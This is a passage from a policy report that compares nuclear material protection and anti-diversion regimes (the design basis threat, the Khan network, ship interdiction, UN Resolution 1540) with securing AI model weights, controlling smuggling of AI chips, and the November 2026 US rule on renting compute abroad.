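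The defences a site needs depend on who might attack it. Governments therefore write a design basis threat, a largely secret description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and any help from employees. The operator builds defences to defeat those attackers, and inspectors test whether they would. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least once every three years.

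Expensive defences can still fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences of the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but the guards were used to false alarms and responded slowly.

Employees pose a bigger theft risk than outsiders. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that insiders took part in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 1992, an engineer at Luch, a research institute near Moscow, carried out 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over five months. The institute did not catch him. Police found the uranium after arresting him on suspicion of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. He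 had no buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed.

### What the amended Convention requires

A 2005 amendment extended the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material to domestic sites, but it took almost eleven years to enter into force. OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 136 parties.

Each party must protect its civilian nuclear material against theft and its civilian nuclear sites against sabotage, and must be able to search quickly for missing material. If it discovers a theft, it must tell the countries concerned as soon as possible, and the other parties must help recover the material if asked.

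The treaty also contains twelve principles, including vetted layers of defence, rehearsed emergency plans and a regulator independent of whoever promotes nuclear power. Another is a graded approach, in which more dangerous material gets stronger protection. The strictest category begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. When such material is stored during international transport, only people "whose trustworthiness has been determined" may enter the storage area.

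However, the *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2005) requires states to apply its principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The treaty sets no minimum design basis threat and leaves each state wholly responsible for its own protection system. It also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock.

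The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects its use, publishes detailed, practical recommendations for protecting nuclear material. They are voluntary, but exporters can make them a condition of trade. A US regulation reproduced by FindLaw, for example, requires countries that receive US nuclear exports to protect them at least as well as the recommendations advise. The IAEA is now revising the current recommendations, which date from 2011. NTI wants the new version to call for formal programmes against insider threats, because the 2011 version contains little on insiders.

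### Securing the Soviet stockpile

The Soviet Union had relied on closed cities, armed guards and close surveillance of its citizens to protect its nuclear material. When it collapsed in 1991, its successor states inherited hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material, often without an accurate measured inventory, and for years they struggled to pay the people guarding it. That year, a law sponsored by US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

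One of several methods the United States used was to remove nuclear material in exchange for compensation. In 1994 a US team packed about 580 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The United States gave Kazakhstan roughly $25 million in money and aid in return. That is a little over $1 million per bomb's worth of uranium, using a common planning figure of 25 kilograms per bomb.

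A much larger programme paid for itself by selling reactor fuel to American power companies. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia made the fuel by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads.

Most of the remaining material stayed where it was, so the US Energy Department paid for fences, detectors, stronger doors and computerised records of the material. By late 2006 it had spent about $1.3 billion and reported securing 175 buildings and about 300 tonnes of material, mostly in Russia. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out that some of those buildings had received only quick initial improvements. By the same planning figure, the cost was very roughly $100,000 per bomb's worth, a tenth of the cost in Kazakhstan. But material that stays in place needs guards, repairs and honest managers for as long as it exists. Russia ended most of the joint work in December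 2014, and since then outsiders have known much less about conditions at its sites.

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the last seizure of kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material was in 1994, which is the most encouraging sign. The programmes probably deserve some of the credit for the lack of seizures that large since then. Russia's economic recovery may also have helped by allowing the state to pay its guards again, or later thieves may have been better at avoiding capture.

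### What the trafficking figures show

The IAEA collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. Nuclear Engineering International gives the latest totals, for 1993 to 2025:

| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| No likely link to trafficking or malicious use | 3,147 | 68% |
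| Total | 4,626 | 100% |

The reports include 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion and which thieves may take for their scrap value. Material is harder to protect in a truck than in a vault, because the walls are thinner and help is much further away. Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and the share was close to 70% in the past decade.

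Very few cases involved material for a bomb. By the end of 2019, 12 incidents in the trafficking category involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, together about 5% of the category, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. A year earlier, IAEA (2019) had also counted four incidents with such material in which the intent was unclear. It noted that some of the seized amounts appeared to be samples from larger unsecured stocks. JAEA's *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要* lists three new trafficking cases in 2024, none involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

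These totals are a minimum. Governments report voluntarily, sometimes late or not at all, and the IAEA leaves out any case that the government concerned has not confirmed. The researchers Zaitseva and Steinhausler, who also used press reports and other open sources, had already found 25 highly credible cases involving weapons-usable material by 2004.

No database can include a theft that nobody noticed. If authorities discover nine in ten thefts, 14 known cases imply one or two unknown ones. If they discover one in four, 14 known cases imply 42 unknown ones. Nobody knows the real proportion, so a fall in reported cases could mean that security has improved or that thieves have become better at avoiding detection.

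### A seizure in Georgia

On 1 February 2006 police in Tbilisi arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a small-time Russian trader. In his jacket he had plastic bags holding about 80 grams of uranium enriched to nearly 90%, which he had offered to an undercover officer for $1 million. He said he could get two or three kilograms more. American laboratory tests confirmed the enrichment. Russian officials said their sample was too small to establish where the uranium came from, and no site has publicly reported it missing.

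The theft therefore came to light at the point of sale, perhaps years after it happened. This is typical. None of the last five cases in Atomic Archive's table of seizures, which ends in July 2001, came to light because a site checked its own stock. Police investigations alone uncovered three, border detectors may have helped with a fourth, and a contamination test revealed the fifth.

A thief who wants to sell what he steals has to approach strangers, and some of them will be police officers. A thief who steals for his own group's use or on behalf of a state can avoid that risk.

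### Stealing a file that is still there

Nuclear accounting works because material that has left a site is no longer there to be counted. According to SecurityWeek, advanced attackers can copy weights without altering the original, so the owner may never learn of the theft. For weights, the nearest equivalent to an inventory is a record of every copy, everyone who opened one, and all data leaving the network.

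Recovering stolen model weights does not remedy the theft, because police who seize a disk cannot tell how many copies exist elsewhere. A hidden mark in the weights can help prove whose model it is and who leaked it, but it does not make the weights secret again. Almost all the benefit of security therefore has to come from preventing the theft or interrupting it before it is complete.

As far as is publicly known, no one has stolen a leading developer's most advanced weights. There is good evidence of three smaller thefts or leaks. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon appeared online. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, apparently through someone with approved research access. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and the company's chief executive said an employee of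 an early customer had leaked it.

So trusted recipients were probably responsible for two of the three, much as insiders were in the nuclear cases. All three became known because somebody posted the files. A group that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to post it, so the lack of known thefts from leading developers is only weak evidence that none occurred.

A model's design secrets are even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this know-how is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. But protecting weights should come first in keeping AI from nonstate actors, because someone who steals know-how still has to pay for training.

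### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the usual yardstick for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attackers each should be able to stop. The attackers' budgets are rough limits for a single operation.

| Security level | Attackers | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
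| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

This is very close to a design basis threat, since each level defines an attacker and then the defences needed to stop it. Level 3 looks like the right minimum against nonstate actors. It could be too low, though, because a state could steal the weights and pass them to a group it sponsors, and because AI is making weaker attackers stronger, as Nevo also warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If AI tools cut the cost of an operation by a factor of ten, a gang with $1 million could do what used to take $10 million, and Level 4 would become the minimum for stopping criminals.

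Developers disclose little about the security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could only give a personal estimate because the companies do not publish this information. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for models with particular abilities, but these recommendations do not show that the defences are in place.

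Anthropic has made one of the more specific claims about protecting model weights. In May 2025, it placed Claude Opus 4 under a security standard with more than 100 controls, meant to stop most nonstate attackers. Shortly before the release, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. That is a serious omission given the record of insiders stealing nuclear material, and it leaves the standard short of RAND's definition of security level 3.

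Level 5 is still some years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls intended to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. The standard begins with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead. A company that orders an ordinary data centre today may find it very expensive to secure later.

### Two hours or nine days

Large models take time to copy, which helps their defenders. A one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a link that carries 1 gigabit per second. If the developer limits the link to 10 megabits per second, copying takes about nine days.

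A slow link works like a thick vault door, so it is useful only if somebody is watching. Suppose the security team has a fixed chance of noticing the transfer on each day that it runs. With invented detection rates, the chance of catching it before the end is:

| Chance of noticing per day | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 20% | 2% | 87% |

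A thief interrupted halfway through copying a model's weights also gets much less than a smuggler who takes half a batch of uranium, because the smuggler still has uranium but an incomplete weights file is normally not a working model.

The limit does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so it must be combined with searches, locked hardware and rules against working alone. It must also apply to the total traffic leaving the protected computers, because the amounts allowed by separate limits on each link add up. It protects small models poorly. A specialised biological model of 10 gigabytes would pass through the slow link in 2.2 hours, as long as the large model takes on the fast one.

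Hosted access creates a further difficulty because the company has to send data out to answer users. A user reading 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes per token, needs about 1,600 bits per second. A million simultaneous users need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in under an hour and a half. A busy service therefore cannot rely on a low limit on total outgoing data. It has to check that the outgoing data consists of answers to users, or keep the machines that hold the weights behind others that pass on only text. A strict limit is much easier to apply where a developer stores or trains a model it has not yet put on sale.

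Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outbound traffic for this reason. Such limits slow researchers who move large files every day. Hendrycks and colleagues list the trade-off between security and productivity among the hard problems of protecting AI. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to raise the limit whenever it slows a project.

### Who should set the threat and inspect

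Much of the nuclear system carries over to unreleased weights. Layers of defence, background checks, working in pairs, rehearsed responses and a duty to warn other countries all make sense for a data centre. The graded approach does too, though the level of protection should depend on a model's tested abilities, since weights have no equivalent of a threshold in kilograms. Removing material carries over particularly well. Clearing a single vulnerable site in the former Soviet Union took an airlift, whereas a developer can delete an unneeded copy of the weights at no cost.

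A hacker who fails to steal model weights can try again the next day from a country that will not extradite him, whereas someone who attacks a vault has to be there and may be shot or arrested. Mock attacks every three years would therefore be far too rare for a developer, which would have to test its defences almost continuously.

The largest gap between nuclear and AI security is in who has authority. The government defines the threat a nuclear plant must defend against, the operator pays for the defences, and an official inspector tests them. For AI, a research organisation has defined the security levels, and each company chooses which one to aim for. This is a poor arrangement because a company pays for its security but would bear only a small part of the harm if somebody used a stolen model to attack a hospital. The company also knows less than an intelligence agency about who is trying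 to break in.

Governments should therefore define the threat that developers must defend against, at least for models found to have dangerous abilities in an agreed test. The intelligence services would write the secret details, and the published version could name a RAND security level. That should be level 3 for now, with insider threats included, and level 4 as soon as developers can reach it. A regulator separate from the officials who promote the AI industry would check compliance, as the amended Convention requires for nuclear power.

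In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes putting full-time auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He wants them to enforce a halt to certain research, but they could check security just as well. They would see whether employees actually work in pairs and whether anyone has quietly raised the traffic limit. Few regulators have staff with the skills to do this. Each inspector is also one more insider, so inspectors should be able to examine the defences without being able to copy the weights.

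The American rule on nuclear exports is a useful model for protecting weights held abroad. A government could bar developers from keeping their most dangerous weights in a foreign data centre unless the host country enforced the same level of protection. This would not require a new treaty, and it would give countries that want such data centres a commercial reason to guard them properly. It would not help with open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

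## Catching and punishing diversion

Diversion means moving a lawfully supplied item to an unauthorised user or use. When locks and licences fail to prevent it, governments have to intercept the goods. A. Q. Khan's sales network diverted goods for years before anyone stopped one of its larger shipments.

### How the Khan network worked

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, ran its enrichment programme, and bought parts through European engineers and traders. From the late 1980s, some of the same people helped him sell centrifuge technology. Iran bought designs and parts, and North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges. Libya placed the biggest order, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, usually estimated to be worth about $100 million.

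The network gave each supplier only a piece of the Libyan order. Scomi Precision Engineering, a company near Kuala Lumpur, made about 25,000 aluminium parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised the work. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Turkish workshops made electrical components, and Tradefin, an engineering firm in South Africa, built the pipework to feed gas to the centrifuges.

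B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, managed orders and payments. On paper, the customer for the Malaysian parts was a Dubai trading company, so the sale looked like ordinary trade with a busy port. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a general export control law at the time, and no official had to approve the sale or the onward shipment to Libya.

In early October 2003, a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying five containers of these parts from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence had followed the cargo from Malaysia. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where inspectors removed the containers without anyone having to board the ship by force.

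The containers held thousands of finished centrifuge parts from a private factory in a country with no weapons programme. Western governments had known that Khan sold designs and samples, but now they had proof that private companies could mass-produce most of an enrichment plant for any paying customer. In December 2003 Libya gave up its weapons programmes and handed over its records, including a warhead design that the network had supplied. Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that March, so the seizure was probably not the main reason, but it made further denial pointless.

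The inspectors also missed another container of parts on the same ship, even though they had good intelligence and the ship was in a friendly port. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans themselves reported it.

### Light sentences

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Pardoned in 2004, then under house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Orders and payments, Dubai | Held in Malaysia without trial, 2004 to 2008 |
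| Gerhard Wisser | German businessman in South Africa | 18 years, suspended (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges | Swiss engineer in South Africa | 13 years, suspended (2008) |
| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer | Five and a half years (2008) |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Swiss engineers | 50 and 41 months (2012) |
| Friedrich Tinner | Their father, also an engineer | 24 months, suspended (2012) |

Lerch and the Tinner brothers had already spent long periods in custody, so they did not return to prison after the verdicts. The penalties were mild for selling most of a bomb programme. Prosecutors had to collect evidence from several countries with different laws, and intelligence services did not want their sources discussed in court. Urs Tinner later said that he had tipped off the Americans himself.

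In the Swiss case, investigators also found electronic copies of nuclear weapon designs among the Tinners' files. The Swiss government had the material destroyed in 2007 to stop it from spreading, but nobody could establish how many other copies existed. The designs had travelled as files, unlike the centrifuge parts that the authorities had seized at a port.

Although Khan's customers were governments, his private suppliers shaped the rules on nonstate actors. Resolution 1540 covers brokering, transit and financing, services the network had relied on. A middleman who will sell to Libya may also sell to a terrorist group, although there is no good evidence that Khan's network ever did. An enrichment plant would have been useless to a group without territory. The warhead designs would have been more useful, but only to a group that already had enriched uranium.

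### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the So San, a ship from North Korea, and found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The missiles were going to Yemen, whose government had bought them legally. The United States found no legal ground for keeping them and let the ship go. President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later.

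The eleven founding countries published a Statement of Interdiction Principles in September 2003, and more than 100 states have since endorsed it. These states promise to stop shipments of weapons and related goods to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern", share intelligence quickly, and strengthen their laws where necessary. They also promise to search suspect ships that fly their flags or are in their ports and waters, and to consider letting other countries board their ships.

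The initiative creates no new legal powers. A coastal state could already search a ship in its port. On the high seas, a warship still generally needs the consent of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, to search a foreign ship, unless that ship has no nationality or its crew are pirates. The initiative mainly gives officials contacts in other countries, practice in joint exercises, and a political commitment to cite when they need a quick answer.

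The United States also signed firmer boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the agreements with Liberia and Panama, failure to reply to a boarding request within two hours counts as consent. A separate 2005 treaty made it a crime to knowingly transport these weapons by sea, but it also requires the flag state's consent for boarding.

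Governments have described only a few interceptions. In 2007, partners stopped equipment bound for Syria that could have been used to test missile parts. In 2011, an American destroyer followed the M/V Light, a North Korean ship registered in Belize and suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize consented to a boarding but the captain refused, and the ship eventually turned back to North Korea. None of the publicly described cases involved a terrorist buyer.

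American officials have claimed much larger totals. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice spoke in 2005 of eleven successes in nine months, and a colleague claimed about two dozen over the following year. But they gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how many of these shipments ordinary police or customs work would have stopped anyway. Officials disagree even about whether the initiative deserves credit for intercepting the BBC China. The Bush administration presented the interception as the initiative's first triumph, but John Wolf, who had been the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, said the operation was separate from it.

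The US Government Accountability Office could not find a way to measure the initiative's results. In 2008 it criticised the agencies for lacking clear procedures and performance indicators. By 2012 they had the procedures but still could not show that their activities had improved other countries' ability to stop shipments. Supporters reply that a network of contacts costs little and that a deterred smuggler leaves no record. Both points are fair, and together they justify keeping the initiative, but they don't show that it accomplishes much. The boarding agreements have the clearest value because they settle the question of consent before an emergency.

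### Following the money

A smuggler's payments often pass through the United States even when his goods do not, because banks settle many international dollar transfers through accounts in New York. Since 2005 a presidential order has let the US Treasury freeze the American assets of people it lists as weapons proliferators. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has asked all countries since 2012 to freeze the assets of people and firms on the UN's proliferation sanctions lists.

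The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of selling missile parts to Iran, shows what this can achieve. American prosecutors charged him in 2014 with using front companies to make 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $8.5 million, after the United States had barred him from its financial system. They seized about $6.9 million by taking equivalent sums from his banks' accounts in the United States, but Li stayed in China, out of their reach.

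Banks screen mostly by comparing names, so screening works best against known traders with repeated business and much less well against a small new group. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and al-Qaeda's start-up budget for biological weapons was less than half that.

Prosecution can reach people whom asset freezes do not. The US Justice Department charged more than 145 people with export crimes in the year to September 2008, many of them over goods for Iran or China. One case began with a tip that Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, was buying 200 triggered spark gaps, a medical component that can also set off a nuclear weapon. A hospital normally needs only a few. Agents had the manufacturer disable the first 66, let the shipment go, and tracked it to Pakistan. Karni got three years in prison.

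### AI chips as contraband

The chips that train and run AI models are the only AI input shipped as a physical good, and smugglers move them much as Khan moved centrifuge parts. Nearly all the evidence of this smuggling concerns sales to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

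Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the allegations in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total for claims that might be false and raised it for cases nobody had noticed, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

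The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch guessed that 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10% to 80% possible. The method divides the known amount of smuggling by this rate, so that range alone can change the estimate eightfold. The second method's agreement supports the estimate only modestly, because both methods rely heavily on the same journalists.

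The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's grey-market method borrows from CNAS's, so the two estimates are not independent either.

Customs data provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often classify the same goods differently, but a $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain that way. Using individual trade records, C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, could document only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total. Large-scale smuggling is therefore very likely, but most of it cannot be traced to specific shipments.

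### Dummy servers and false papers

The largest prosecution so far resembles the Libyan order. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and two other men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the final user, but a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

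The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to inspect the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and reused some of them for a visit by the US Commerce Department. Security cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. The charges are unproven, but an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels is easy to fool. Switching on a random sample of machines and running a test would be a better check.

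The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an indictment over servers that allegedly went to China through third countries with false papers. The Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns a planned route through Thailand. In a smaller, finished case, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global.

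Smuggling chips to China is profitable even if officials seize many of the shipments. Epoch notes that buyers there may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler sells at m times what he paid and loses a share q of his shipments, he breaks even when (1 − q) × m = 1. Officials would have to seize a third of all shipments to eliminate his profit at 1.5 times the price, and half at twice the price. Deterrence therefore has to come mainly from prison sentences, which have little effect on a buyer in China, where reselling these chips is legal.

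American policy has also reduced the incentive to smuggle chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, though more powerful chips remain worth smuggling. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for chips up to that level case by case, which could allow up to a million to go to China legally, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

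A company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. No chips entered China, so estimates of smuggling exclude such cases.

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which also rescinded the unused controls of January 2025, covers this kind of rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed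 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

An operator also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving such a customer after the sale, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Operators of centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The bureau exempted systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

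Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count together, to stop an operator from dividing a large customer among several buildings.

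The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent company, are exempt if the exporter reports them. That exemption could be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. An exporter who checks only the buyer's address would miss the Chinese ownership.

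The rule closes a gap between buying chips and renting them, but it will be difficult to enforce, because data centre operators will have to find out who owns each large customer and some will not check carefully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip controls in general assume governments can check how chips are used after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and block access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

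The rule also targets companies from certain countries, so it does little against a criminal gang. A gang could register a company in France and rent any amount of computing power without needing a licence. The ownership checks might still help investigators afterwards by leaving a record of who rented what.

### Eight chips to run a model

The amount of computation needed to train and run a model explains why chip controls matter so much for states and so little for small groups. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the trained model takes about 2 × N operations per token.

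*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10^24 operations. On chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, this would take about 2 million chip-hours and cost about $4 million at $2 an hour, excluding staff and failed experiments. Eight such chips would need almost 30 years to train Kimi K2 and about 1,000 years to train a model that required 10^26 operations.

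The ratio of the two formulas is 3 × D. Someone running Kimi K2 would therefore have to process about 46 trillion tokens, far more than most users ever will, to use as much computing power as training it did.

Memory is usually the tighter limit on running a model, since the weights have to fit on the chips. AMD (2026) loaded all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 onto eight of its MI355X chips, with room to spare, and checked that it answered test questions correctly. The published file is slightly too large for eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, but newer chips hold more. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) describes a cheaper set-up, in which the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 Thinking ran on eight workstation cards but answered too slowly to meet the test's response-time target. That delay would ruin a commercial service but wouldn't stop an attacker, who can leave the machine running overnight.

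Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, although it warned that small models may do worse in real use than on benchmarks. Dangerous uses can also be cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

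If enforcement had stopped all but 0.1% of the chips in Epoch's median estimate, the remaining 660 H100s would still be enough for about 80 machines that can each run Kimi K2 Thinking. A group outside China would not need to smuggle chips, because it could rent eight H100s for about $11,500 a month. The eight MI355X chips in AMD's test come to less than 5% of the threshold in the new American rule.

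Chip controls cannot stop a terrorist group from running a model it already has, and a few machines may be enough for a single serious attack. But the controls can limit how many copies the group runs at once, which matters for a campaign against thousands of targets. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) says Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3 commercially, and a group would have a hard time hiding hundreds of such clusters.

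The more important effect of chip controls is probably indirect. If they slow the companies that publish model weights, everyone who depends on those weights waits longer. But controls could also encourage companies to publish weights, because a developer without enough chips to serve its customers has more reason to let them download the model and run it themselves. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it would be unwise to justify chip controls as a counterterrorism policy.

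### What officials can still intercept

| What moves | Who can stop it | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, customs officers and inspectors | Small lots, repacked servers and false end users |
| Rented computing power | The data centre, at any moment | Small rentals and customers with false identities |
| Payments | Banks, especially when the payment is in dollars | Small sums, cash and some cryptocurrency |
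| A website offering stolen weights | The hosting company | File-sharing networks and private disks |
| A copied file | Only the developer, before the file leaves its network | Nearly everything after that |

The difference between the last two rows became obvious in March 2023, when Meta asked websites to take down copies of its leaked LLaMA model. Some sites did, but people kept passing the files directly to each other. Customs checks could not have helped, since a file can cross a border over an encrypted connection or on a coin-sized drive.

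Punishment is still possible after a copy has been stolen. Over about a year, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, pasted confidential files about the company's AI chips and systems into a note-taking program and then uploaded them to a personal account. Google found out months later, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A conviction like this cannot retrieve the files, but it may deter other employees, who have careers and homes to lose. It will do less to deter a hacker in a country that won't extradite him.

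For unreleased weights, governments should therefore treat interception as a way to limit the damage from a theft rather than undo it. The two-hour clause in the ship-boarding agreements is worth copying. Countries with large data centres could agree in advance that if one of them reports a stolen model running on a named machine, and the host government does not answer within two hours, the operator must suspend the customer and preserve the evidence. Thieves can disguise the weights or use their own hardware, so this would catch only those who are careless or who want to run the model at scale, which requires renting many chips and makes them visible again. The Khan case also suggests that countries should agree in advance which of them will prosecute and how it may use intelligence in court.

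Once a model's weights are published, police have no illegal transfer to intercept, because everyone who has a copy holds it lawfully. They can act only against a planned crime, and investigators may find evidence of one in rental records and payments.

People can also divert hosted access, usually by stealing or reselling a legitimate customer's account. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that an international group had collected stolen keys to its AI services, disabled some of the safeguards and sold access. A court let the company seize a website central to the scheme. A provider can cut off diverted access within seconds by cancelling the stolen key. Governments should require providers to report such thefts to the police and to one another.

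## Checking whether states comply

A country needs the right laws and officials to intercept goods and stolen accounts, so members of a regime need a way to find out which countries have both. Under Resolution 1540, nearly all of that information comes from the countries themselves.

### Reports, the matrix and invited visits

In 2004 the Security Council called on every state to report within six months on how it was implementing Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee's small group of experts turns each state's report into a matrix, a long table with a row for each measure the state could take, such as a ban on private possession of nerve agent or a rule for guarding pathogens in transport. The experts mark whether the state has a law on the subject and whether the law carries penalties. They add what they find in other official sources, and the state can send corrections.

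Checking whether states comply with Resolution 1540 is desk work. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2022), experts visit states by invitation, to discuss reports, action plans, matrices and assistance. They don't search buildings or count materials.

The Council set no penalty for missing the deadline. Mozambique sent its first report more than sixteen years late, which brought the number of states that had reported to 185 of the UN's 193 members by March 2022. The number was still 185 four years later, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by a research organisation that follows the Council. The Committee's 2022 review of implementation found that 61 of those 185 states had reported only once.

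### What the percentages count

For the same review, the experts added up the measures they had recorded for all states and compared the total with the number possible:

| Duty | Share of possible measures recorded |
|---|---|
| Giving nonstate actors no support (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| Prohibiting their weapons activities (paragraph 2) | 77% |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3) | 51% |
| Accounting and physical protection (paragraph 3) | 40% |

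By type of weapon, the shares were 61% for nuclear, 58% for chemical and 50% for biological.

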